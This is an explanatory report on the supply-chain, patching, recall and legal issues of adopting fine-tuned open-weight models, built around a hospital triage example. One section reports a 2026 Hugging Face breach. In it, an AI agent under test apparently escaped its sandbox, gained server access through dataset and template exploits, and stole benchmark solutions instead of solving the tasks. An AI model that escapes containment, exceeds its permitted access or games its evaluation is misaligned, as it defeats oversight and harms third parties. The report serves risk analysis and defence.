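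The next step is a silent run, in which the model labels every incoming letter but nobody acts on the labels. Dutta and colleagues ran the sepsis model this way for almost six months, storing a new score for each patient every 15 minutes without showing it to staff. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a similar study of 1,357 consecutive patients, in which the model made its predictions before the final diagnosis and the researchers did not adjust it during the study. A silent run includes the misspelt, incomplete and wrongly addressed letters that people tend to leave out of a test set. It can't show whether nurses will trust the labels too much or too little, so the hospital should introduce the model in one clinic first and keep checking a random sample of letters marked routine.

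The hospital should decide in advance when it will test again and when it will switch the model off. It should repeat the whole test whenever it changes the model version, adapter, chat template or compression setting, adds a clinic, or changes how nurses define "urgent". It should also track the share of letters the model flags each week. If the model usually flags 26% of the family doctors' letters and the figure drops to 15%, staff should go back to reading every letter in order of arrival until someone has found out why.

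## Where supplier checks, vulnerability tracking and patching fall short

Most organisations already have procedures for buying, checking and updating software. The hospital, for example, sends each new supplier a security questionnaire, follows notices of newly found flaws and installs urgent patches within two weeks. These procedures suit the server that runs its model and the libraries that load it, but they suit the model itself much less well because they rely on conditions that ordinary software usually meets and downloaded weights often don't.

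### Suppliers with no reason to answer

Under official guidance, organisations should question their AI suppliers and put security requirements in contracts. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), Australia's cyber security and signals intelligence agency, asks for due diligence on each vendor and for suppliers to report vulnerabilities and incidents when they discover them. It suggests contract terms including audit rights, continuity requirements and limits on training with the customer's data. Seven foreign agencies, including the US National Security Agency, joined the Directorate for a revised edition in March 2026.

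These demands work on a supplier who wants the customer's business. The volunteer who compressed the hospital's model has no contract with the hospital and may never reply to its messages. The provider is easier to identify, but it gives its weights away and has promised the hospital no support. ODNI's 2022 paper recommends starting a dialogue with everyone involved early in a model's development, but an adopter who downloads a finished model is too late to do that.

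The supplier's identity may also be uncertain. Daily Security Review's *Fake OpenAI Repo Trended on Hugging Face Before Malware Found*, about the fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, suggested that hubs verify accounts before letting them publish under a major AI organisation's name. That would stop the crudest impersonations, but a rule covering only exact names would have missed this one, because the account was called Open-OSS.

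There is little data on what adopters check. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), a security framework from the US non-profit MITRE, states that most organisations will acquire models with "little or no method" of determining the risks of running them. It bases this claim on the cost of training models and their opacity, and cites no survey. The Australian Signals Directorate refers to surveys, but these counted organisations that had suffered data leaks, breaches or poisoned data, not those that had examined a model before using it.

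The hospital could get some of what a questionnaire normally provides by paying a company to supply and support an open-weight model. The company could promise to report new flaws and answer questions about how it handles the files, but it would probably know no more than the hospital about what was in the pre-training data.

### Code review and vulnerability databases

A code reviewer can read the Python files and chat template that come with a model and work out what they will do. *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, recommends that two people review any code that defines a model's architecture. Nobody can review the weights this way, because no line in them corresponds to an instruction such as "put this clinic's letters last".

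The coalition also suggests recording which library functions a model's software calls during development and validation, then raising an alarm if it makes different calls later. The hospital could use this to catch model code that unexpectedly opens a network connection. The alarm would not catch a wrong label, because the software makes the same calls whether it labels an emergency letter correctly or marks it as routine.

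Vulnerability databases depend on someone being able to locate a defect and say which versions contain it. The best-known catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), gives each published flaw a number, and organisations compare the affected versions with the software they run. The flaws that Zafran found in Hugging Face's diffusers library can be tracked this way because adopters can tell from the library's version number whether they need to update. The coalition's advice on CVEs likewise concerns the components used to develop AI, such as libraries and tools.

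Faults in a model's behaviour are much harder to list. Suppose a researcher discovers that the hospital's source model ranks women's chest pain too low. The fault may affect thousands of derivatives, each to a different degree, because fine-tuning can weaken an inherited bias, strengthen it or leave it unchanged. A derivative whose model card lists the wrong parent would not appear among the affected models. Whether the behaviour counts as a vulnerability also depends on the use, since the fault doesn't matter to a company that uses the same model to translate invoices.

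A notice about such a fault would be most useful if it included the test that revealed it. The hospital could then run the test on its own fine-tuned copy instead of guessing from the version number.

### Why adopters cannot simply install a fix

When a software company patches a product, its customers replace the faulty files. But if the hospital replaced its weights with the provider's corrected version, it would lose its fine-tuning. Because it trained a LoRA adapter, it could try applying that adapter to the corrected model. This might work if the provider changed very little, but it can fail badly even when the fix and the adapter are both sound.

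The two-layer classifier from the first section shows how. The hospital's fine-tuning subtracted 1 from the first weight, changing the first layer from (2, 3) to (1, 3), and added 0.5 to the head, changing it from 1 to 1.5. Suppose the provider finds that the second feature should not count and releases a new version with a first layer of (1, 0) and a head of 2. On letters without the second feature, this version gives the same scores as the provider's old one, because 1 × 2 equals 2 × 1. But if the hospital applies its old changes to the new version, the first layer becomes (0, 0) and the head 2.5. Every letter then scores 0, which gives a probability of 0.5, so the model can't tell an emergency from a routine referral.

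The safe course is to fine-tune the new source model, then repeat the tests for accuracy, bias, safeguards and hidden behaviours. Fine-tuning on 20,000 letters may take hours, but the testing takes far longer. The silent run of the sepsis model in Massachusetts lasted almost six months, and testing of that length is hard to reconcile with a rule that urgent patches be installed within two weeks.

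The hospital can shorten the delay by keeping a fixed set of labelled letters and a script that runs every test, and by deciding in advance which tests a corrected model must pass before limited use. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that comparisons against reference data are worthless if someone has tampered with that data, so the hospital should protect the letters as carefully as the model. Until the model is corrected, the hospital can work around some faults. For example, if the model underrates women's chest pain, nurses can read all letters about chest pain themselves. If nobody can tell which letters the fault affects, the hospital has to switch the model off.

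The provider may also never fix the fault, or may fix it only in its next model, which the hospital would have to assess from the beginning.

### Recalling a model

A recall depends on knowing who has the product. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares GPT-4o, which OpenAI hosts itself, with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b. Withdrawing an open-weight model makes it harder to find, but there is no reliable way to stop people using and sharing the copies they have.

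The hub's download counts don't solve this, because they don't identify who has the copies. Some copies will have been merged into other models whose users have never heard of the original.

Because recall works so badly, Casper and colleagues put more weight on what a provider does before release. They discuss staged deployment, in which the provider first gives people partial access, watches for unexpected uses and can still change its safeguards before making the weights public. They also list developing better methods for tracing released models as an unsolved technical problem.

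An adopter can at least arrange to find out when a model is withdrawn and respond. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends a registry of the exact model versions that an organisation has tested and approved. If the hospital adds every machine and department that uses each version, it can carry out its own recall within a day. Nobody will notify the hospital of a withdrawal, so it also needs a named person who regularly checks the provider's announcements and the hub pages of the earlier models from which its model was built.

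### Models that change on the provider's servers

Hosting makes recall easy for the provider but takes control of changes away from the adopter. Under ordinary change control, an organisation tests an update before deciding whether to install it. In April 2025, GPT-4o users received a faulty update and then its reversal without installing either.

A model's behaviour can change even if the model stays the same. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that a hosting company may change its server configuration without notice, altering the model's behaviour in ways too subtle for customers to detect. For example, the company might start using a more heavily compressed copy.

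Suppose the hospital used a hosted model and sent it the same 500 artificial letters every week. If randomness in the system normally changed about five labels from one week to the next, 25 changes in a week would be strong evidence that something was different. Such a test detects broad changes much better than narrow ones. If an update affected one letter in 1,000, there would be a 61% chance that none of the 500 test letters was affected.

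An adopter of a hosted model should ask for a fixed version, advance notice of changes and a date before which the provider will not retire it. These terms would put the continuity requirements in the Australian guidance into practice. Retirement is a particular problem after hosted fine-tuning, because the adopter never receives the weights and could lose its fine-tuned model along with the source model. The adopter should keep its training data, settings and tests so it can start again with another provider.

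Fine-tuning also complicates change control inside the organisation. Software teams usually build and test a program in a lightly protected environment, then move it to the secure one that holds real data. As Kressel and colleagues point out, a model trained on sensitive information may contain it, so the organisation must treat the model as sensitive too. If the hospital fine-tunes on real letters, it needs a strongly protected environment from the start of development. It also can't send the weights back to an outside developer for debugging, as it might with an ordinary program.

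### Whether models need controls of their own

ODNI considers existing supply chain frameworks adequate if people adjust how they apply them. That view is reasonable for the questions those frameworks were designed to answer, such as who made a product, who could have altered it and what an attacker would gain. Answering those questions is enough to show that the hospital should avoid the volunteer's copy.

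The Coalition for Secure AI writes that traditional security measures alone cannot address the problems of AI supply chains. It also criticises the AI security frameworks of Google, MITRE and Microsoft, which it says concentrate on attacks against models already in use and neglect provenance, integrity checks and pre-trained models from untrusted sources. Yet most of the coalition's remedies are familiar, including access controls, digital signatures, dependency scans and code review.

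*SAFE-AI* is a compromise between the two positions. Kressel and colleagues agree that current frameworks don't fully cover the risks of AI, but they keep the existing list of security controls in Special Publication 800-53, the catalogue that US federal agencies use. They mainly add guidance for the people who assess those controls, including interview questions and answers. They apply this guidance separately to a system's environment, software platform, model and data, because the same control can mean different things for each. For example, restricting access to a server does little to protect a model whose users can extract training data by asking for it.

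Both sides of the dispute would keep the existing procedures and differ mainly over how much to add. The stronger argument for adding more is that models can have faults that no attacker planted. A conventional supply chain check can end once the buyer knows that a trustworthy maker produced the product and nobody altered it, but a model that passes this check can still be biased or unfit for its new purpose.

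Security guidance often leaves those failures out. ODNI's methods address foreign intelligence services and other adversaries, and *SAFE-AI* explicitly excludes fairness and reliability. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) goes further, treating low-quality or biased data as a supply chain risk even without an attacker. But according to its list of changes, its section on performance testing first appeared only in the March 2026 edition.

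### What an adopter can do without the provider

The table compares the main demands of the Australian guidance and the coalition's paper.

| Demand | Made by | Can the adopter meet it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Use file formats that cannot run code | Both | Usually, by converting the files |
| Limit what the model and its users can access | Both | Yes |
| Test before use and at intervals | Both | Yes |
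| Keep a registry of approved versions | Australian guidance | Yes |
| Prepare a plan for incidents involving models | Both | Yes, though a lasting fix may need the provider |
| Verify signatures on the weights | Both | Only if the provider signs them |
| Obtain a bill of materials that covers training data | Both | Only as far as the provider discloses it |
| Rebuild the model from its components | Australian guidance | Rarely, since it needs the data, the code and enough computing power |
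| Receive reports of vulnerabilities and incidents | Australian guidance | No |
| See audit results and evidence of secure development | Coalition | No |

An adopter of an open-weight model can do most of the work that involves its own copy, but it depends on the provider for nearly everything that happened before the download. An adopter of a hosted model can use its contract to ask for audits and incident reports, but it can't inspect the model files or control when they change.

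The coalition wants organisations to prohibit the deployment of any model that lacks proper provenance documentation. If the documentation had to cover the training data, most models on the hub would fail. The rule would be practical for a bank choosing among a few well-documented models, but many smaller adopters would probably ignore it or fill in the forms with guesses.

The Australian guidance recommends pruning, compressing or fine-tuning a model before use to reduce the risk from malicious changes. This makes sense against malware hidden in the digits of the weights, because small changes to those digits can destroy it. It protects much less well against backdoors, which can survive these techniques or even depend on them. The guidance says only that the techniques can help against some attacks, but a hurried reader might still conclude that the hospital's fine-tuning had made its model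 safe.

### NIST's unfinished overlays

NIST, which maintains the 800-53 catalogue, is preparing control overlays for AI. These select the controls that matter for a particular kind of system and explain how to apply them. The overlays could settle much of the argument about which controls models need, but NIST is behind schedule. It had aimed to issue a first public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In a January discussion draft, NIST (2026) moved that date to between April and June 2026 and planned to finish the whole series in 2027 if resources allow.

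NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed the January outline as the latest overlay text when NIST updated the page on 20 October 2026. The main change was the name, because an executive order of 29 September requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

The January outline covers the use and fine-tuning of predictive AI. One of its two examples is a model for screening job applications, which the employer updates after learning which hires succeed. This resembles the hospital's sorting of letters. The proposed controls include analysing the impact of changes, scanning for vulnerabilities and recording provenance. NIST also asked readers whether the catalogue needs entirely new controls, so it has not ruled out the coalition's position.

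The outline assumes that an organisation has already implemented NIST's baseline for moderate-impact systems. A small clinic that downloads a model is unlikely to have done so. A separate volume on adapting generative AI, which would cover chat assistants, comes later in the series. Until these documents are final, adopters can use the outline as a checklist but not as a settled standard.

### The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face

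A breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 tested adopters' dependence on one hub. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent of unknown origin. A later timeline from the company, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), identified it as an agent that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. The agent had escaped its test environment, and Hugging Face believes it broke in to steal the benchmark's solutions instead of solving the tasks.

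The agent got in through the servers that automatically process datasets uploaded to the hub. It first used a dataset in the HDF5 format to read files on a server, including passwords and access keys. It then ran its own code through a template written in Jinja2, the language used for chat templates. Adopters face the same kind of risk when they open other people's files. Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 of the agent's actions, taken over four and a half days.

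OpenAI later published its own technical report, which, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), shows that the intrusion went deep into the company's systems. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* adds that the agents obtained permission to write to code repositories, and warns against treating access, modification and publication as the same.

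| What the agents could have affected | What the companies reported | Reported in |
|---|---|---|
| Production servers | Agents ran code on 41 and fully controlled at least one | Axios |
| Private code | Agents downloaded four repositories | Axios |
| Customers' content | Agents accessed five datasets, apparently connected with hacking benchmarks | Schneier on Security |
| Public models | No evidence of tampering | Hugging Face |
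| Published software packages and container images | Verified clean | Hugging Face |

The last two rows give different levels of assurance. On 16 July, Hugging Face said it had verified its software packages, but for the public models it said only that it had found no evidence of tampering. According to the later, firmer timeline, the attack affected no customer-facing models, datasets or packages apart from the five datasets. This is plausible given the agent's apparent motive, since altering other people's models would not have helped it with the benchmark, but a criminal with the same access might have behaved very differently.

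Adopters could check part of this themselves. If the hospital had recorded its model's fingerprints before 9 July, when the intrusion began, it could download the files again and compare their fingerprints with the recorded ones. If it recorded them after the breach, a match would show only that the files had not changed since the recording. A provider's signature would also help if the provider kept its signing key outside the hub.

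Besides hosting models, Hugging Face publishes the transformers and diffusers libraries. An attacker who could alter a widely used library could compromise its users without altering any model. Many adopters also keep private models and access tokens on the hub, and Hugging Face advised users to replace those tokens after the breach. Nvidia's agreement to buy the company adds a commercial dependence, and the Australian guidance notes that control over a supplier may change.

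The hospital can reduce its exposure by keeping its own copies of the model and libraries, with their fingerprints, and starting the system from those copies. The system could then keep working if the hub were offline for a week. The hospital should also know where else the provider publishes the weights.

Hugging Face's investigators first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked requests containing real attack commands. They switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that they could run on their own servers, so they also didn't have to send the stolen credentials outside the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and vet such a model before they need it. An organisation that follows this advice has another third-party model to trace, test and keep in the registry.

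## Who is responsible for a modified model

A hospital that modifies a free model can't make the provider answer its questions, but the law requires some providers to share what they know. The hospital can also be legally responsible for the finished system, depending on what it changed and what it uses the model for.

The European Union's AI Act distinguishes models from systems. The weights the hospital downloaded are a model, and the software that uses them to sort letters is a system. Under the definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, whoever develops a system and puts it into service under its own name is that system's provider, even if nobody else uses it. A deployer only uses a system. An adopter can therefore be a provider under the Act (a "legal provider") without having trained the source model.

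Being the legal provider matters most for high-risk systems, whose providers must manage risks, use suitable data, keep technical documentation and show that the system meets the EU AI Act's requirements. A system is high-risk if it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment, or if it has a use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as emergency patient triage.

### How an adopter becomes the legal provider

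The European Commission's *Article 25* page lists three ways an adopter that starts with someone else's finished system can become its legal provider.

| What the adopter does | Example |
|---|---|
| Puts its own name on a high-risk system | A hospital group rebrands a triage product |
| Substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk | A hospital adapts a sepsis product for children, whom its maker had excluded |
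| Changes another system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk | A hospital turns a general chat assistant into a triage tool |

Fine-tuning counts as a substantial modification only if the maker did not plan for it in its original assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the purpose the maker assessed. Epic, for example, lets hospitals fine-tune its sepsis model. If a maker in Europe did the same and covered the fine-tuning in its assessment, a hospital that followed the maker's plan would remain a deployer.

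Many cases will be harder to decide. The Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026, when the Brussels think tank CERRE published a report on the subject, *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*.

A system's intended purpose is the use its maker specifies in instructions, sales material and technical documents. Under draft guidelines from May 2026, a maker could not avoid the high-risk rules by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms of service if its examples or general marketing promoted those uses, as datalawgy explains in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding, however, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

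### What the original provider must hand over

When an adopter becomes the legal provider of a system, the original provider loses that status but must cooperate. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, specified that cooperating means supplying enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing.

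But the duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A cautious provider can therefore avoid it with one sentence, and the adopters who most need the documents may not get them.

Under a separate rule, the legal provider of a high-risk system and any supplier of its components, including models, must agree in writing on what information, access and help the supplier will give. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not, even if they give the models away. A company whose model has millions of downloads probably could not sign an agreement with every hospital that uses it. Under the amended Act, adopters and providers can both be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaching this rule.

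None of these Article 25 duties applies yet. The amendments moved the start of the high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. Delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities led to the postponement.

Systems already in use before the relevant date are exempt from the high-risk rules until their design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. This exemption could discourage improvements. If the hospital replaced its source model in 2029 to remove an inherited bias, the change could bring the whole system under the rules.

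The amendments also allow deployers, and providers of systems that are not high-risk, to process sensitive data such as ethnic origin when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct harmful bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. The hospital might need this permission to compare real outcomes between ethnic groups, but could test the model with invented mentions of a hostel without it.

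### When fine-tuning makes someone the provider of a model

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. These rules have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. Providers of these models must document them for regulators and for companies that build on them, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most powerful models, which pose what the Act calls systemic risk, must also assess and reduce that risk.

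The EU AI Act doesn't specify when an adopter that modifies a general-purpose AI model becomes the provider of a new one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat the adopter as a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Their indicator of such a change is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

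For many language models, the guidelines estimate training compute as

C ≈ 6PD

where P is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens and C is the number of arithmetic operations. Suppose the hospital's model has 8 billion weights and its provider trained it on 15 trillion tokens. The hospital fine-tunes it on 20,000 letters of 400 tokens each, going through them three times.

| | Tokens | Operations |
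|---|---|---|
| Original training | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| One-third threshold | 5 trillion | 2.4 × 10²³ |
| Hospital's fine-tuning | 24 million | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ |

The hospital's computing is about 1/200,000 of the threshold. To reach the threshold, the hospital would have to train on its archive about 625,000 times. A larger model would not change this, because the model's size, P, cancels out of the two calculations. The formula overstates the hospital's computing, since LoRA skips some of the arithmetic of full training.

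An adopter who cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute uses a fixed threshold instead, which is a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk. The hospital's modification would still use about 29,000 times less compute than the lower threshold.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* accordingly says that adopters become model providers only in exceptional cases. Cursor may be one such case, because it says its training of Composer 2 used about three times as much computing as the base model's training, or about nine times the threshold. If the Commission counted the computing in the same way and considered Composer 2 a general-purpose model, Cursor would have to document its own changes and training data, but not Moonshot's.

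The threshold is less useful as a measure of risk. Guo and colleagues severely weakened a model's safeguards with 100 harmless examples, and publishers of "uncensored" models often remove refusals with very little computing. The Commission could still decide that such a change significantly alters a model's systemic risk, because the threshold is only an indicator. But a publisher that checked only how much computing it had used would conclude that it had no duties.

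The volunteer who compressed the hospital's model would also fall below the threshold, since compression normally involves little or no training. It is therefore possible that nobody has a legal duty to document the copy the hospital downloaded. In hosted fine-tuning, the provider may count as the one modifying the model, because control of the weights is an important factor under the guidelines.

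### Exemptions for open-source models

Providers of open-source general-purpose models do not have to prepare the documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, unless the model poses systemic risk. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

To qualify, a provider must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute the model without paying. A licence does not qualify if it bans commercial use or requires users to buy a further licence above a certain number of users. Proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses are acceptable. The licence for Kimi K2.5 is a borderline case because it requires large commercial products to display the model's name,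 which could count as either a restriction based on scale or ordinary attribution.

The exemption is based on the assumption that an open release is already transparent. Such a release does disclose the weights and architecture, but the European Commission acknowledges that it may reveal little about the training data. It may also omit the tests the provider ran and the failures it found. The hospital can therefore expect a summary of the training content from an open-source provider, but has no general right to the fuller documentation that a commercial provider owes its customers.

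The exemption also fits poorly with Article 25. An open-source provider need not prepare documentation for everyone who builds on its model, but it must still make a written agreement with an adopter whose system is high-risk.

### US bank supervision

American bank supervisors have usually held banks responsible for the models they buy. In their 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, they expected banks to apply the same principles to models they bought as to those they built. A bank was to get evidence from the vendor about the model's design, testing and intended use, justify any changes it made for its own business, and check the model's results against its own outcomes. If the vendor kept details secret, the bank had to rely more on checking results. It also needed a plan in case the vendor stopped supporting the model.

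On 17 April 2026 the three federal bank regulators replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which they expect to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), they also withdrew a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models and a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering. The new guidance still covers vendor models and validation, but the regulators ask each bank to match its efforts to its size and risks.

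Reg Report's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes one of the regulators, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, as saying that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". But KPMG (2026) explains that supervisors can still criticise a bank if poor model risk management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

The new guidance covers other forms of AI but explicitly excludes generative and agentic AI, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. It therefore applies to a conventional credit score that a bank buys but not to a chat assistant that a bank deploys, even though the assistant's source model is probably much harder to examine. It is unclear whether the guidance covers a language model that a bank has fine-tuned to give loan applications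 one of three labels, because the model began as a generative model but the bank uses it as a classifier. A cautious bank would apply the guidance anyway. The regulators have said they will ask for information about generative and agentic AI, which could lead to further rules.

### US medical devices

Under US law, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The FDA infers this intent from labels, advertising, the product's design and other evidence. A model that its provider offers as a general assistant can therefore fall outside device law but become subject to it when another company fine-tunes the model and sells it for triage. That company would then have to show that its product is safe and effective for triage or, in many cases, that it is substantially equivalent to a device already on the market.

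Congress excluded some software that supports clinical decisions. To qualify for the exclusion, the software must work with medical information and support a health professional, and it must not analyse medical images or signals. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, instead of relying mainly on the software.

The hospital's model would probably meet the first three conditions, but the last is doubtful. Showing nurses only an urgency label makes attacks and data leaks harder, but nurses can't see why the model chose that label. They can read the letter, which helps, but a letter wrongly marked routine might wait days before anyone reads it. The emergency directives that Weissman and colleagues obtained from general chatbots would be even harder to fit within the exclusion.

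US law also lets device makers get advance approval for specified changes, such as retraining on new data. This resembles the EU's treatment of changes that a maker planned for in its original assessment. Advance approval is of little use when a hosted model's provider makes the change, because the device maker cannot describe an update it knows nothing about.

It is less clear how far the FDA's rules reach software that a hospital builds solely for its own patients.

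### What contracts can and cannot shift

Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that it is not always clear who has to comply after a modification, and sets out contractual approaches for both sides. The parties can agree by contract who supplies documents and who pays for a loss, but they generally can't change who is responsible to a regulator. Article 25 mentions contracts that divide the duties differently, but only for companies that put their name on someone else's system, not for adopters that modify a system or change its purpose.

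| Term | What it commonly provides | Effect on the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable-use terms | Ban on certain uses, sometimes including medical decisions | It could lose the right to use a model that tests well |
| Disclaimer | Model supplied "as is", with no promise that it suits any purpose | It has little chance of recovering losses from the provider |
| Limit on liability | Damages capped, often at the fees paid | The cap may be zero for a free model |
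| Indemnity | Vendor pays for certain claims by outsiders, usually about copyright | Claims over harm to patients are often not covered |

The Apache 2.0 and MIT licences, which are common on model hubs, both disclaim liability. Indemnities are mostly available to paying customers, and many exclude claims that arise from the customer's data or changes. An indemnity that excludes any claim about a modified model stops protecting the customer as soon as they add an adapter, whereas one that excludes only claims caused by the modification still covers faults that were already in the source model.

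Even if the hospital had negotiated an indemnity for harm to patients, it would have to show where the fault came from. Suppose a woman with chest pain came to harm after the model marked her letter as routine. The vendor could blame the hospital's adapter, and the hospital could blame a bias inherited from the source model. The hospital would have a much stronger case if it had tested the source model before fine-tuning and kept the results.

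### Whether providers or adopters should bear more of the duty

The argument for putting more duty on providers is that only they know what was in the pre-training data, which tests failed and what they tried to fix. A thousand adopters could each spend weeks investigating and still not find answers that the provider could publish once for all of them. Many adopters are also small and have nobody qualified to search a model for backdoors. The European Commission accepts part of this argument and gives model providers a particular responsibility because companies that build on their models need to understand those models.

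Some argue that adopters should bear more of the responsibility because they choose how the model is used. If a hospital trains an adapter so that a chat model can sort referral letters, the model's provider did not choose that use, has never seen the hospital's patients and cannot check what the adapter does. Open-source providers often earn nothing from a particular adopter and have no way to monitor or stop its use of the model. If providers were liable for every use, they might stop publishing weights or allow only a few approved uses. That would also hurt adopters who test their systems carefully, and would remove the main alternative to hosted models.

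The two arguments concern different facts, so the law need not choose entirely between them. It is reasonable to make the hospital prove that its system works on its own letters, since nobody else could do this properly, but much less reasonable to expect it to account for pre-training data it has never seen. The EU's rules broadly follow this division but leave large exceptions. A provider can avoid the duty to cooperate by forbidding high-risk uses, and an open-source provider can withhold most of its documentation.

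A better compromise would be to keep protecting open-source providers from liability for uses they did not choose, but require them to disclose known failures and the tests they ran. This would be little work for a large company, since it already has the information. It could still burden a volunteer or a university group, so a lower standard for very small publishers would be sensible.

### How the rules apply to the hospital

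The rules differ in what an adopter must show, but in each case some of the evidence lies with the provider.

| Rules | What the adopter must show | What it often cannot know |
|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk system | Risk management, suitable data, documentation, accuracy and human oversight | Whether the pre-training data was suitable; all the known failure modes |
| EU, general-purpose model above the compute threshold | Documentation of its own changes, a copyright policy and a summary of its own training content | The original training compute |
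| US bank supervision | Sound management of the model's risks | The vendor's design choices and full test results |
| US medical device | Safety and effectiveness for the intended use, or equivalence to an existing device | How the source model will behave after the next hosted update |

If the hospital is in the EU, it will probably be the system's legal provider, because it built the system from downloaded weights and uses it under its own name. It will not be the provider of a general-purpose model, because it used far less compute than the threshold.

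It is less clear whether the system is high-risk. Sorting letters into emergency, urgent and routine resembles the emergency triage in Annex III, but the letters come from family doctors, not from patients arriving at an emergency department. The software may also be a medical device, and European device law has special rules for devices that a hospital makes for its own use. The hospital needs legal advice on both points. Until it has answers, it would be safest to prepare for the earlier date, 2 December 2027.

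The hospital should write down now what the system is for and which letters and decisions it does not cover, because much of the hospital's legal position depends on that description. It should also ask the provider in writing for its documentation, known failure modes and permission for medical use, and keep a copy of the request even if the provider doesn't reply.
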